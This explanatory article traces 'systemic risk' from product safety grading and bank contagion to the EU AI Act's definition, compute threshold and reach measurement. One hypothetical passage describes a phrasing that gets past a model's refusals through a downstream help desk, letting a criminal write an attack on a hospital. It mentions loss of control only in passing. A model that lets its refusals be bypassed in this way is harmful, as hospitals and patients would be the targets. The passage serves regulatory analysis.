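# What makes a risk systemic: cascading effects, speed, few triggers and irreversibility in AI and platform regulation

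## How product safety law judges risk

Systemic risk is the risk of harm to a whole system, such as a market, a network or a society. In finance, the term has long referred to failures that spread from bank to bank, and the European Union now uses it in two laws on digital technology. The Digital Services Act of 2022 applies it to the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Act of 2024 applies it to the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Both laws require the provider, the company that develops the model or runs the platform, to look for systemic risks and reduce them. A Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out how AI providers can do this and names features that help make a risk systemic. For example, the harm may set off further harms, happen faster than people can respond, start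 from a few people or events, or be hard to undo.

These features are easiest to understand by comparison with ordinary product safety law, the source of much of the AI Act. As Carey explains in *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025), the Act rests on the New Legislative Framework, a template that EU lawmakers traditionally used for product safety. The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*), which is nearly the same definition used for hammers and toys.

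The word "combined" is imprecise. A small burn that happens daily and a death that happens once in a decade might both count as large risks, and the definition gives no formula for comparing them. For consumer goods, however, EU authorities have a procedure detailed enough to work through with numbers.

### Grading a hammer

National authorities in the EU warn one another about dangerous goods through an alert system called Safety Gate (formerly RAPEX). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024) sets out how they grade the danger. It builds on earlier guidelines, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/417* (2019), which include a worked example about a hammer whose head is too weak.

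The authority begins with a harm scenario, the sequence of events that leads from the defect to the injury. For example, a hammer's head breaks as someone knocks a nail into a wall, and a piece flies into the person's eye and blinds it. Under the 2024 rules, the scenario should take the shortest path to the harm, in five steps at most.

Then the authority decides how severe the injury is. The four levels differ mostly in how far the victim recovers. Level 1 needs only first aid. Level 2 may need a hospital visit, with more or less full recovery within six months. Level 3 normally means a hospital stay, and the victim loses some function for more than six months or permanently, as with the loss of sight in one eye. Level 4 covers death or disability above roughly 10%.

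For the probability, the authority estimates each step and multiplies. A test of the weak head suggests 1 chance in 10 that it breaks during the hammer's life. The user's upper body takes up about a tenth of the space into which the pieces can fly, the head is about a third of the upper body, and the eyes are about a twentieth of the head. That gives

1/10 × 1/10 × 1/3 × 1/20 = 1/6,000.

The last step is to look up both values in the European Commission's grid:

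| Probability over the product's life | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 50% | high | serious | serious | serious |
| above 1/10 | medium | serious | serious | serious |
| above 1/100 | medium | serious | serious | serious |
| above 1/1,000 | low | high | serious | serious |
| above 1/10,000 | low | medium | high | serious |
| above 1/100,000 | low | low | medium | high |
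| above 1/1,000,000 | low | low | low | medium |
| below 1/1,000,000 | low | low | low | low |

The hammer is a high risk, one grade below serious. If the head were a little over six times as likely to break, the probability would pass 1/1,000 and the risk would be serious, the grade at which authorities turn to withdrawals and recalls.

Because some of these inputs are crude guesses, the European Commission recommends repeating the calculation with other values. Its example is a candle with seeds in it. The seeds can catch fire and set the curtains alight, and the fumes can kill someone in another room. The first estimate of the overall probability is 0.00675, which at severity 4 is a serious risk. Lowering the chance that anyone inhales the fumes from 5% to 0.1% reduces the estimate to 0.000135, but the risk is still serious. Most rows of the grid span a factor of ten, so an assessor can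 be quite wrong about the probability and still get the right grade.

When a product can hurt people in several ways, the authority takes the highest grade and does not add the risks up, because an assessor could easily think up hundreds of scenarios and the total would keep growing. The authority also leaves the number of items on the market out of the calculation. The probability of 1/6,000 is for one hammer. If a million people owned such a hammer, about 167 of them would lose the sight of an eye, but the grade would be the same. The authority considers sales figures only afterwards, when it decides what to do. Even a less-than-serious risk may then call for quick action if very many people use the product.

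### Checks before sale, recall afterwards

Ideally, manufacturers deal with hazards before they sell a product, so no authority has to calculate the risk. They do much of this by following standards and legal limits. For example, a toy for children under three may not have small parts that fit entirely inside a specified test cylinder, since a child could choke on them, and no toy may contain more than 5 mg of benzene per kilogram. If a product meets the relevant European standard, authorities presume it is safe in the respects the standard covers.

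The AI Act treats high-risk AI systems, such as software that sifts job applications or helps to run a power grid, the same way. The provider has to show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. A system can pass with some risk remaining. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, notes that Article 9(5) requires the provider to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, and compares this with the safety engineering rule that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable.

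Once goods are on sale, national market surveillance authorities check them. They can fine companies, and as the European Commission explains in its November 2025 guidelines for businesses, they alert other countries through Safety Gate when they find something dangerous. A withdrawal stops further supply. A recall goes further and gets back what people already have. (For an AI system, the Act's definition of a recall also includes disabling it.)

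Authorities use these powers often. EUbusiness' *Cosmetics the most dangerous products on EU market* reports 4,671 alerts for 2025, the most since the system started in 2003, and 5,794 follow-up actions by national authorities. The Commission sees these figures as a sign of growing effectiveness. That may be right, but alerts could also have risen because there were more dangerous goods.

### Four assumptions

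This way of judging risk works well only when the harms are largely independent of one another, an investigator can trace each of them to one product, they occur slowly enough for a recall to prevent most of them, and someone can repair the damage or pay for it. Neither of the Commission's documents states these conditions outright.

The hammer fits this description. A whole batch may be made of bad metal, but the heads break at different times and in different places. After a few injuries, an authority can identify the manufacturer and have the other hammers recalled. The victim's blinded eye will not recover, but the victim can claim compensation, and the permanent harm is limited to the victim's own life.

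When many devices fail independently, the manufacturer can predict roughly how many will fail each year and plan for it. If one million devices each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given year, the expected number of failures is 1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation (the usual measure of how far a number varies from its average) is √(Np(1−p)), or about 10, where N is the number of devices and p the probability. In almost every year, between 70 and 130 devices will fail.

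Now suppose that all the devices depend on one component, and that a fault in it, also with probability 1 in 10,000 a year, disables them all at once. The expected number of devices disabled each year is still 100. But in 9,999 years out of 10,000 nothing happens, and in the remaining year a million devices stop. The standard deviation is now N√(p(1−p)), or about 10,000, a thousand times what it was.

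An assessor who followed the Safety Gate method would give both sets of devices the same grade, because each single device is as likely to fail as before and does the same harm to its owner. Accident records would not help much either. With the shared fault, the chance of seeing no failure at all in ten years is 99.9%. (The European Commission does warn authorities not to infer a low risk from a clean accident history.)

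The spread matters even when the average is the same, because damage is rarely proportional to the number of broken devices. A repair service that can handle 100 broken devices a year cannot handle a million in one morning, and if the devices are insulin pumps, neither can the hospitals. The spread would be irrelevant only to someone who cared solely about the total number of broken devices over ten thousand years. It can also be large when failures are only partly dependent. If the correlation between any two devices is only 0.01, the standard deviation is already about 1,000.

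### Where the assumptions fail

The shared fault is an example of what the Code calls asymmetric impact, meaning harm out of proportion to the number of people or events that trigger it. One event causes a million breakdowns, so it is a mistake to count them as separate accidents.

A cascade, in which one failure causes others, makes harm hard to trace to one product. A candle that ignites a curtain, which then gives off fumes, is a very small cascade, and an investigator can still trace the harm to the candle. Tracing is harder if a fault in payment software shuts pharmacies and a patient goes without medicine, because the patient never used the software and the pharmacy's own equipment worked. A scenario of at most five steps, along the shortest path to harm, leaves little room for such a chain. Cascades also violate the assumption that failures are independent, since the first failure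 makes the next one more likely. One feature of systemic risk can therefore conflict with more than one assumption of product safety assessment.

High velocity means that the harm unfolds faster than anyone can detect and stop it. Recalls take time, and the European Commission's rules give it four working days to handle an alert, counted from when the notification is complete. That is fast enough for hammers, which injure people one at a time over years, but too slow for a fault that reaches every connected device within an hour. However, a company that can switch its product off remotely can act much faster than one that has to collect hammers, so the speed of the harm has to be judged against the speed of the available response.

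Product safety law also considers irreversibility, so this criterion does not draw a sharp line between product risk and systemic risk. Safety Gate's severity levels already depend on whether the victim recovers, and the 2019 guidelines state that authorities can justifiably put more effort into preventing irreversible harm than temporary discomfort. The AI Act also considers irreversibility for high-risk AI systems, separately from its rules on systemic risk. When the Commission considers adding a use to the Act's list of high-risk uses, Article 7(2) requires it to weigh, among other things, how easily someone could correct or reverse the outcome. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" also includes serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Product risk and systemic risk differ here mainly in scale, since a product assessor asks whether an injured person will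 recover, and someone assessing a systemic risk asks the same about a power grid or a whole society.

These four features leave out uncertainty, which Carey lists among the marks of systemic risk, along with ripple effects, another name for the cascade. Nobody may know enough to say how likely the harm is. A laboratory can test a hammer head, but not how likely a general-purpose model is to erode democratic processes, one of Carey's examples. Without some estimate for each step, the grid can't be used. A sensitivity analysis helps when the guess may be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, but it doesn't help much when the guess could be anything.

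### Another use of the term

Outside EU law, "systemic risk" often means something else. The best-known example is the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on general-purpose AI that governments commissioned after the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. When the first edition came out in January 2025, Computer Weekly described its section on systemic risks as covering the broader societal risks of deploying AI, beyond what any individual model can do.

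The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), uses the term in roughly the same sense, for risks that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. The whole report is narrower in scope than the 2025 edition and leaves out subjects such as privacy, copyright and environmental impact. Its chapter on systemic risks now covers only two, effects on the labour market and on human autonomy (people's ability to form their own beliefs and act on them). The report warns in a footnote and in the glossary that the AI Act uses the term differently.

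In practice the two senses hardly overlap. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) lists the systemic risks that the Code names: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over AI, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation. Bengio and colleagues classify most of these as "malicious use" and loss of control as a "malfunction". They do call mass job losses a systemic risk, but the Code's list does not include them.

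## Bank failures and the origin of systemic risk

The idea of systemic risk comes from banking, where one firm's mistake can make another fail. Banks lend out most of their customers' deposits and keep only a little as cash. As Schwarcz (2008) explains in *Systemic Risk*, if frightened depositors all demand their money at once, the bank runs out of cash and defaults, and other banks that lent to it or kept deposits with it lose money too. About 2,000 American banks failed each year from 1930 to 1933. Economists formally defined the danger much later, mostly in the 1980s and 1990s. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* dates the concept's entry into policy to the Lamfalussy Report of 1990, a central bankers' report on payments between banks.

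### What the definitions cover

*What Is Systemic Risk, and Do Bank Regulators Retard or Contribute to It?* (Kaufman and Scott, 2003) defines systemic risk as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". The evidence for this risk is that most or all of the parts move together, as when many banks in one country fail at about the same time. The Atlanta Fed's *Notes from the Vault* calls this probably the best definition so far, but objects that "breakdown" is vague. It is hard to tell whether the run on the British bank Northern Rock during the financial crisis put the whole system at risk of a breakdown.

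Kaufman and Scott found three reasons in the literature why banks can fail together. The first is a big shock, such as a deep recession, that hits nearly every bank at once, much as the faulty component in the previous section disabled a million devices together. The second is a chain reaction, in which one bank's default ruins its creditor, whose default ruins the next. The third is a common shock, which can spread between banks that owe each other nothing. One bank's losses make investors wonder which other banks have made similar loans, and they pull their money out of anything that looks similar until they know more.

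Schwarcz's own definition is narrower. An economic shock has to trigger a chain of failures or of significant losses, and the chain has to make capital more expensive or harder to get. He illustrates the last condition with the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which came close to default in 1998 after Russia stopped paying its debts. The fund had such large contracts with other firms that the Federal Reserve feared a rush to close them would stop some credit markets from functioning, and it brokered a settlement. When another hedge fund, Amaranth, failed later, its losses stayed within a small and isolated market. The two were the same kind of business, but only the failure of Long-Term Capital Management threatened the supply of capital. (*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* credits Schwarcz with a different definition, about successive losses along a chain of institutions.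 That wording is Kaufman's, and Schwarcz quotes it before giving his own.)

After the 2008 crisis, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) defined systemic risk in EU law and set up the European Systemic Risk Board to watch over the financial system as a whole. In the regulation's current wording, systemic risk is a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the EU's internal market and the real economy (the economy outside finance). Since an amendment in 2019, serious harm to the real economy of a single member state is enough. Under the regulation, any type of financial firm, market or infrastructure may be systemically important "to some degree", so a firm's importance does not depend on its legal form.

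None of these three definitions requires permanent harm. Only one that Hendricks (2009) offers in *Defining Systemic Risk* comes close. It describes a shift from one equilibrium to a much worse one, with feedback that makes the shift hard to reverse. In banking, part of the damage often reverses. Kaufman and Scott note that once investors have sorted sound banks from unsound ones, money may flow back to the sound ones.

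### How a loss travels from bank to bank

A small example shows how a chain reaction works. Bank A owes B 100, B owes C 80, and C owes D 80. Each bank has some capital, the amount by which its assets exceed its debts. B has 50, C has 8 and D has 5. For simplicity, assume B and C have no other creditors.

Bank A fails and repays only 40% of the 100 it owes B. B loses 60, which is 10 more than its capital, so B also fails and can pay C only 70 of the 80 it owes. C loses 10, has capital of 8, and fails with a shortfall of 2. D therefore receives 78 of the 80 C owes it, and the chain stops because D still has capital of 3 after losing 2.

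That calculation assumes that failing costs nothing. In reality lawyers have to be paid, and a failing bank has to sell things quickly and cheaply. If the failures of B and C each destroy another 20 of assets, the result changes:

| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital at the start | 50 | 8 | 5 |
| Loss if failure is free | 60 | 10 | 2 |
| Result | fails, 10 short | fails, 2 short | survives with 3 |
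| Loss if each failure destroys 20 | 60 | 30 | 42 |
| Result | fails, 30 short | fails, 42 short | fails, 37 short |

In the first version, the three banks' losses add up to A's unpaid 60 (50 + 8 + 2). Each bank's capital absorbs part of the loss, so the loss shrinks at every step and a long enough chain will end by itself. In the second version, the failures add 40 to the original loss, and D, which never dealt with A, loses more than C did. Whether a cascade dies out or grows depends on how much damage each failure adds and how much the next firm can absorb. If B had started with capital of 60, neither C nor D would have lost anything.

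Chains like this seem to be rarer than the domino image suggests. Kaufman and Scott looked at Continental Illinois, the seventh-largest bank in the United States when it failed in 1984. Nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits with it or had lent it money. The government protected all of its creditors, but congressional staff estimated what would have happened otherwise. If creditors had lost 60 cents on the dollar, more than ten times the actual loss, 27 banks would have become insolvent, while a loss of 10 cents would have made none insolvent. A later simulation by Furfine, which Kaufman and Scott also cite, used American interbank loans from early 1998. With a loss rate of 40%, the failure of the largest borrower brought down between two and six other banks, which together held less than 1% of all bank assets.

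The causes of bank failures in the Depression are more disputed. Schwarcz cites one study that attributes a third to a half of the failures to contagion and cash shortages, and another that attributes the failures mostly to the banks' own weaknesses.

The bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers in September 2008 suggests that fear can do more harm than unpaid debts. In *Rethinking the financial network*, a speech he gave as a Bank of England official, Haldane (2009) points out that market participants believed Lehman was a party to about $5 trillion of credit default swaps (contracts that insure against a borrower's default). The net payouts turned out to be about $5 billion, a thousandth of that. Nobody knew this at the time, and banks hoarded cash because they feared lending to an "infected" bank. By the following April, the International Monetary Fund had cut its forecast for world growth in 2009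 by more than five percentage points. Haldane concedes that nobody will ever know how much of this Lehman caused, but anyone looking only at who owed money to Lehman would have expected a much smaller crisis.

### Why connections help until they hurt

When losses are small, banks are safer with more links to one another, because they can share the losses. Suppose ten banks each have capital of 10, and a borrower who owes 100 pays back only 40. If one bank made the whole loan, it loses 60 and fails, but if all ten shared the loan equally, each loses 6 and survives.

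Now suppose the borrower owes 1,000 and again pays back 40%. If one bank made the whole loan, it fails, and most of the loss falls on its own depositors and other creditors, while the other nine banks are unharmed. If the ten banks shared the loan, each loses 60 and all ten fail, because the links that protected them from the small loss spread this larger one to all of them.

Haldane calls such networks "robust-yet-fragile". Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, prove a more general version of this idea. In their model, banks owe money to one another but must first pay other debts, such as wages and customers' deposits. A bank that runs short has to abandon its investments early and recovers only a fraction of their value. As long as shocks are small, the safest network is one in which every bank spreads its debts equally over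 all the others, and the most fragile is a ring, in which each bank owes everything to one neighbour. Once shocks pass a certain size, spreading the debts widely makes contagion worse. A network divided into groups of banks with few links between them is then safer, because depositors and other outside creditors of the affected group bear more of the loss and the other groups are spared. The model covers only losses on direct contracts, so it leaves out the kind of panic that followed Lehman's failure.

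A long quiet period is therefore weak evidence of safety. Haldane describes the years from 1997 to 2007, when the financial system withstood oil price shocks, wars and the end of the dotcom boom, and seemed able to repair itself. Meanwhile, its links were multiplying. In data on 18 countries, cross-border holdings grew about 14-fold between 1985 and 2005, and the links between countries grew about sixfold. A few hubs had very many connections, while most other members had few. A network like that copes well with random failures, because most of them hit members with few connections. But the failure of a hub can stop it from working, so ten years without a crisis may only mean that no hub was in trouble.

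Haldane also blames the crisis on banks becoming more alike. Each bank tried to reduce its own risk by diversifying, but they all moved into the same lines of business and managed their risks in similar ways, so the banking system as a whole became less diversified.

A bank has little reason to worry about any of this. In the working paper version of *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2013) show that banks may take account of their immediate creditors and still ignore the effects on everyone further along the chain. Schwarcz compares this to a tragedy of the commons, in which every farmer overgrazes a shared pasture, and considers it the main argument for regulation. Kaufman and Scott have more faith in banks. In their view, the banks with uninsured deposits at Continental Illinois had kept those deposits small relative to their capital.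 Both views can be right, because Continental's creditors were watching a bank they dealt with directly, while D in the example above has no dealings with A and may not know that A matters to it.

### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

The fastest large bank run on record was at Silicon Valley Bank in California in March 2023. It was the 16th-largest bank in the United States. Its customers were mostly technology companies and their investors, and insurance covered only about 6% of its deposits. After the bank announced plans to raise new capital, investors and depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion on 9 March, according to the state regulator's figure in Banking Exchange's *FDIC Assumes Control of Silicon Valley Bank*. Customers were due to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, according to Senate testimony by Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, quoted in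 Coinspeaker's *SVB Customers Tried to Withdraw All of Bank's Deposits in Final Days*. Regulators closed the bank that day.

The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023) sets this run beside earlier ones:

| Bank | Start of run | Share of deposits insured | Share withdrawn | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois | May 1984 | 15% | 30% | 7 business days |
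| Washington Mutual | September 2008 | 74% | 10.1% | 12 business days |
| Wachovia | September 2008 | 61% | 4.4% | 15 business days |
| Silicon Valley Bank | March 2023 | 6% | 25%, with 62% more due | 1 day, with the rest due the next |
| Signature Bank | March 2023 | 10% | 20%, with 9% more due | 1 day, with the rest due the next |
| First Republic | March 2023 | 32% | 57% | 5 to 10 business days |

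Continental Illinois lost about 4% of its funds per business day, and Silicon Valley Bank lost six times that share in one day.

Regulators offered three explanations for the speed of the 2023 bank runs: faster technology for withdrawals, social media, and large uninsured deposits held by customers who knew one another. The St. Louis Fed gives most weight to the third. Big companies could already move money electronically in the late 1970s, and an official involved in the Continental Illinois rescue described that run, too, as lightning fast. Smartphones may have saved smaller depositors some hours, or at most a day or two. But the depositors in 2023 were unusually closely connected. Many Silicon Valley Bank customers had the same venture capital backers, who advised them to withdraw their money, and the customers passed the warning on to each other. The entire run at Signature Bank consisted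 of about 1,600 withdrawals, averaging $11.6 million each. A small group of people can therefore start a very large and very fast event if they all watch the same signals.

The authorities had to judge over a weekend whether the failures would spread. According to the GAO's *Bank Regulation*, a review by the US Congress's audit office, the Federal Reserve and the federal deposit insurer thought more runs were likely if they left uninsured depositors unprotected. The Treasury Secretary agreed, and the government guaranteed all deposits at the failed banks. On 12 March the Federal Reserve created an emergency programme that offered banks loans of up to a year, and about $74 billion was outstanding by 19 April. Nobody can test whether the runs would have spread without these measures. The guarantee may also do harm later, since depositors who expect a rescue have less reason to check on their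 bank.

The Federal Reserve's own inquiry (2023) doesn't settle the question of speed, because it examined the bank and its supervision only up to 8 March, the day before the mass withdrawals. Federal Reserve staff also wrote the report in under seven weeks.

Twenty years before March 2023, Kaufman and Scott had concluded that the faster a shock travels, the less a bank can do to protect itself once the shock has begun, so the protection has to be in place already. The authorities were also lucky that 10 March 2023 was a Friday, which gave them the weekend to respond.

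### Measuring a bank's importance

Since 2011, regulators have tried to put that protection where it matters most. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, scores the largest banks in five categories: size, interconnectedness (how much a bank and other financial firms owe one another), substitutability (how hard its services would be to replace), complexity and cross-border activity. Each category counts for a fifth of the score. Within a category, a bank's score is roughly its share of the total for all the large banks in the sample.

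For example, a bank might have 3% of the total for size, 4% for interconnectedness, 4% for substitutability, 2% for complexity and 2% for cross-border activity. The average is 3%, or 300 basis points (hundredths of a percent). The threshold for a globally important bank is 130 points. At 300, the bank must hold extra capital equal to 1.5% of its risk-weighted assets, which are its assets adjusted for how risky they are. Higher scores bring higher surcharges. In the earlier example, this policy would raise B's capital from 50 to 60.

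The score estimates how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. It is based mainly on the bank's size and its place in the financial network.

But the indicators have gaps. Silicon Valley Bank was not on the list of globally important banks, and none of the five categories measures whether a bank's depositors all know one another. Acemoglu and colleagues also argue that some popular measures of a bank's place in the network can identify the wrong banks as the most dangerous. In their model, the most dangerous bank is the one "closest" to all the others, where distance reflects how strongly each bank would suffer from another's distress.

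### What technology law took over

EU technology law borrowed from financial regulation the term "systemic risk", the concern with harm that spreads, and the practice of giving extra duties to a small number of very large providers. But it changed which system is considered at risk. Carey points out that financial systemic risk arises inside a network of institutions, when the collapse of one part disrupts the rest. The AI Act's concept is much wider because it also covers harm that a model does to the society around it. A bank either pays its debts or defaults, but there is no similar test for whether a country's public debate has failed.

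Assessors mainly lack data on who depends on whom. To repeat the calculation for banks A to D with an AI model, an assessor would need to know which businesses use the model, which other businesses rely on them, and how long each could manage without it. A fallback system or spare staff would correspond to a bank's capital. A model's provider may know its direct customers but will rarely know their customers. Banking also lacked a complete map of its dependencies before its crisis, and Haldane was still asking for one in 2009. Financial regulation has since gone further than technology law in mapping dependence on technology. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, and supervisors use these registers to identify the suppliers that many firms depend on.

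AI and platform regulation also lacks a supervisor with a view of the whole network. In finance, the European Systemic Risk Board brings together the heads of the national central banks and the EU's financial supervisors, under the president of the European Central Bank. It collects data, ranks the risks, keeps a common set of indicators, and issues warnings and recommendations, though it can't force anyone to act on them. The AI Act and the Digital Services Act mostly place their duties on one provider at a time, and neither sets up a body to collect data on dependence across all of them. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* cites other scholars who similarly complain that financial regulators have fairly explicit mandates and indicators, while the AI Act's idea of risk still centres on individual firms or groups of firms.

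Even financial regulators know little about the use of AI in their own sector. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, reported that most of these authorities were at an early stage of monitoring it. The Board paid particular attention to banks' reliance on a few AI suppliers. That December, scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board reported on how AI could amplify existing risks in finance. Their concerns included the concentration of suppliers, the speed of automated decisions and the use of similar models by many firms, which could lead them all to sell the same assets at once.

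## The EU AI Act's definition

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that meets three conditions. It must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the model's provider through the companies that build on the model to the people who use their products.

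The European Commission's online edition of the Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The standard therefore rises whenever a company releases a more advanced model.

The AI Act's definition doesn't require the system to break down, as Kaufman and Scott's definition for banking did, or one failure to cause another, as Schwarcz's did. Harm can spread across the value chain simply because many products contain the same model.

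### From a model to its users

Suppose a new model can find unknown flaws in software and write programs that exploit them, tasks that older models do badly. The provider trains the model to refuse requests to do either and sells 500 companies access to it. Each company, which the Act calls a downstream provider, builds a product on the model. One builds a programming assistant, and another builds a help desk for an online shop. If each product has 2,000 users, up to a million people use the model, many of them without knowing it.

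Then someone finds a way of phrasing requests that gets past the refusals. It may also work in the programming assistant and the help desk, because both use the same model. A criminal banned by the model's provider can now use the shop's help desk to write an attack on a hospital that may never have bought anything from any of these companies.

This risk plausibly meets all three conditions. Older models could not have written the attack, attacks on hospitals endanger public health and could disrupt the market, and one weakness affects up to 500 products. If the shop had only left its customers' addresses unprotected, the risk would not have come from the model's capabilities or spread beyond the shop.

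A downstream company can keep a risk from spreading further, for instance by limiting its help desk to questions about orders. But under the definition it is enough that the risk *can* spread, so the model's provider can't rely on every customer to do this.

### Which models the rules cover

Under Article 51, as reproduced by the compliance firm Prighter, a general-purpose model counts as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

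Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act also has a shortcut. If a company used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. A common rule of thumb estimates this number as six times the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) times the pieces of text, or tokens, in the training data. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives

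6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24,

which is just below the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, the model would be just above it. As Carey notes, the count also includes fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data. About 25 models had passed the threshold by 2025.

The provider of such a model has to notify the Commission, but may argue that the model's specific characteristics keep it from posing a systemic risk. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh argue that high-impact capabilities alone should never be enough to classify a model as systemically risky, because even a model with near-perfect safeguards would then qualify. Recital 111, by contrast, treats a model with high-impact capabilities as presenting systemic risks. The provider's right to object may reconcile the two positions, since the Commission can start from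 the capabilities and the provider then has to show why the risk is absent.

For the Commission's own decisions, Annex XIII lists criteria such as the number of parameters, the training data, the computation, the model's autonomy and its number of users. The law presumes a high impact through reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Carey objects that the Annex does not explain how to weigh the criteria against one another. (Carey also describes the training threshold as a rate per second and mentions a threshold of a million end-users. The Act counts total operations and gives no figure for end-users.)

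All providers of general-purpose models must meet documentation and copyright requirements. Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate it, including with adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave. The provider must assess and reduce the systemic risks from the model's development, sale and use, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. The article does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

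The Act's recitals, which explain the law but impose no duties, indicate some of the risks the legislators had in mind. According to recital 110, systemic risks increase with both capabilities and reach. Its examples include easier development of chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, and discrimination or disinformation at scale. The cascade familiar from banking is only one of the examples, described as a chain reaction that could affect a whole city or field of activity.

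### A late addition

High-risk systems fall under a different part of the Act. Carey points out that the Act never defines "high risk" in general and instead identifies these systems by their use, such as serving as a safety component of a product or working in a listed field like hiring. A company's software is normally a high-risk system if it uses a general-purpose model to sift job applications, but not if it uses the same model to write birthday poems. The model's provider has the same Article 55 duties in both cases.

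The Commission's original 2021 proposal would have regulated AI according to its use. In late 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which had no single use. Negotiators tried terms such as "foundation models" and "frontier models" before settling on "general-purpose AI models", and they added the concept of systemic risk late in the process. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached agreement in December 2023.

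Carey sees a gap between the two sets of rules. A general-purpose assistant outside the listed high-risk fields is subject mostly to transparency duties, even if millions of people rely on it. If the company that sells the assistant did not develop the model, the heavier duties fall on the model's provider, which may know little about how people use the assistant.

### Counting users

The Act refers to reach without explaining how to measure it. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, proposes a method. (The study gives its authors' views, not the Commission's.) It defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, for example by typing questions. Someone who only reads an article that a model wrote does not count, because otherwise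 almost every internet user would.

Under the proposal, companies that offer a model to many people would report each month how many of them sent more than a set number of requests. An authority would then add up the reports for each model, since the model's developer often cannot see its final users. For example, if 300 customers connect their own software to a model and one of them runs an app with two million users, the developer sees only 300 users. If the app's company also reports, the total is 2,000,300. That is one too many, because it includes the app's company, but it is much closer to the true number.

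Companies with few users would not have to report. That is sensible for each company, but if 5,000 apps with 1,000 users each all fall below the reporting threshold, the total could miss five million people. Röttger and colleagues considered using surveys instead but rejected them, partly because most people don't know which version of a model they are using. Public figures such as download counts are no better, since they don't show how many people use a model in a given month.

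The paper's main reason for measuring reach is bias. A chatbot that tends to argue against AI regulation may change few minds in any one conversation, but it could influence public debate if millions of people use it. This could happen even if the model is not advanced. According to the paper, reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, so these risks are probably less severe than those of frontier capabilities. But the paper infers from how widely people use these models that the harm is almost certainly already happening.

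The method deliberately ignores where people use a model. If 50 engineers used one to run power grids, its measured reach would be tiny, so counting users can't replace mapping who depends on whom.

A companion study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* deals with capabilities instead. To identify the most advanced models, it condenses each model's scores on many tests into a few numbers using a statistical method called principal components analysis.

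Under Article 3(65) of the AI Act, a systemic risk has to be specific to high-impact capabilities. But the European Commission accepts that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks, for example through their reach, and Article 51 lets it designate a model as having systemic risk because of its impact. Such a model may not have high-impact capabilities, so its provider could have a duty to manage systemic risks even though none of the model's risks fit the definition.

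### The law in December 2026

In 2026 the EU amended the Act with a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which mainly postpones the rules for high-risk systems. The regulation is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

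The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the omnibus did not roll back any rules already in force. The chapter on general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, so the omnibus did not raise the threshold of 10^25 operations or relax Article 55. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the changes mostly cosmetic and argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are still too demanding and that the EU has only given itself more time.

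The Commission can change the training threshold by delegated act, without a new law. Hacker and colleagues reported in June 2026 that the threshold was being considered for revision. More efficient training lets a company reach the same capabilities with fewer operations, so a dangerous model might stay below the threshold. As companies spend more on training, models far behind the best will also exceed it.

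There is still little guidance on what systemic risk means. The Commission published guidelines in July 2025 on which models the rules cover, but *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion* (Palumbo, 2025) observes that they deal with scope and procedure and do not explain what systemic risks are. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked the standards bodies for a standard on general-purpose models, and it refers providers to the Code of Practice. Hacker and colleagues write that signing the Code creates a presumption of conformity with the law, but European Parliament Research explains that only a harmonised standard can do that.

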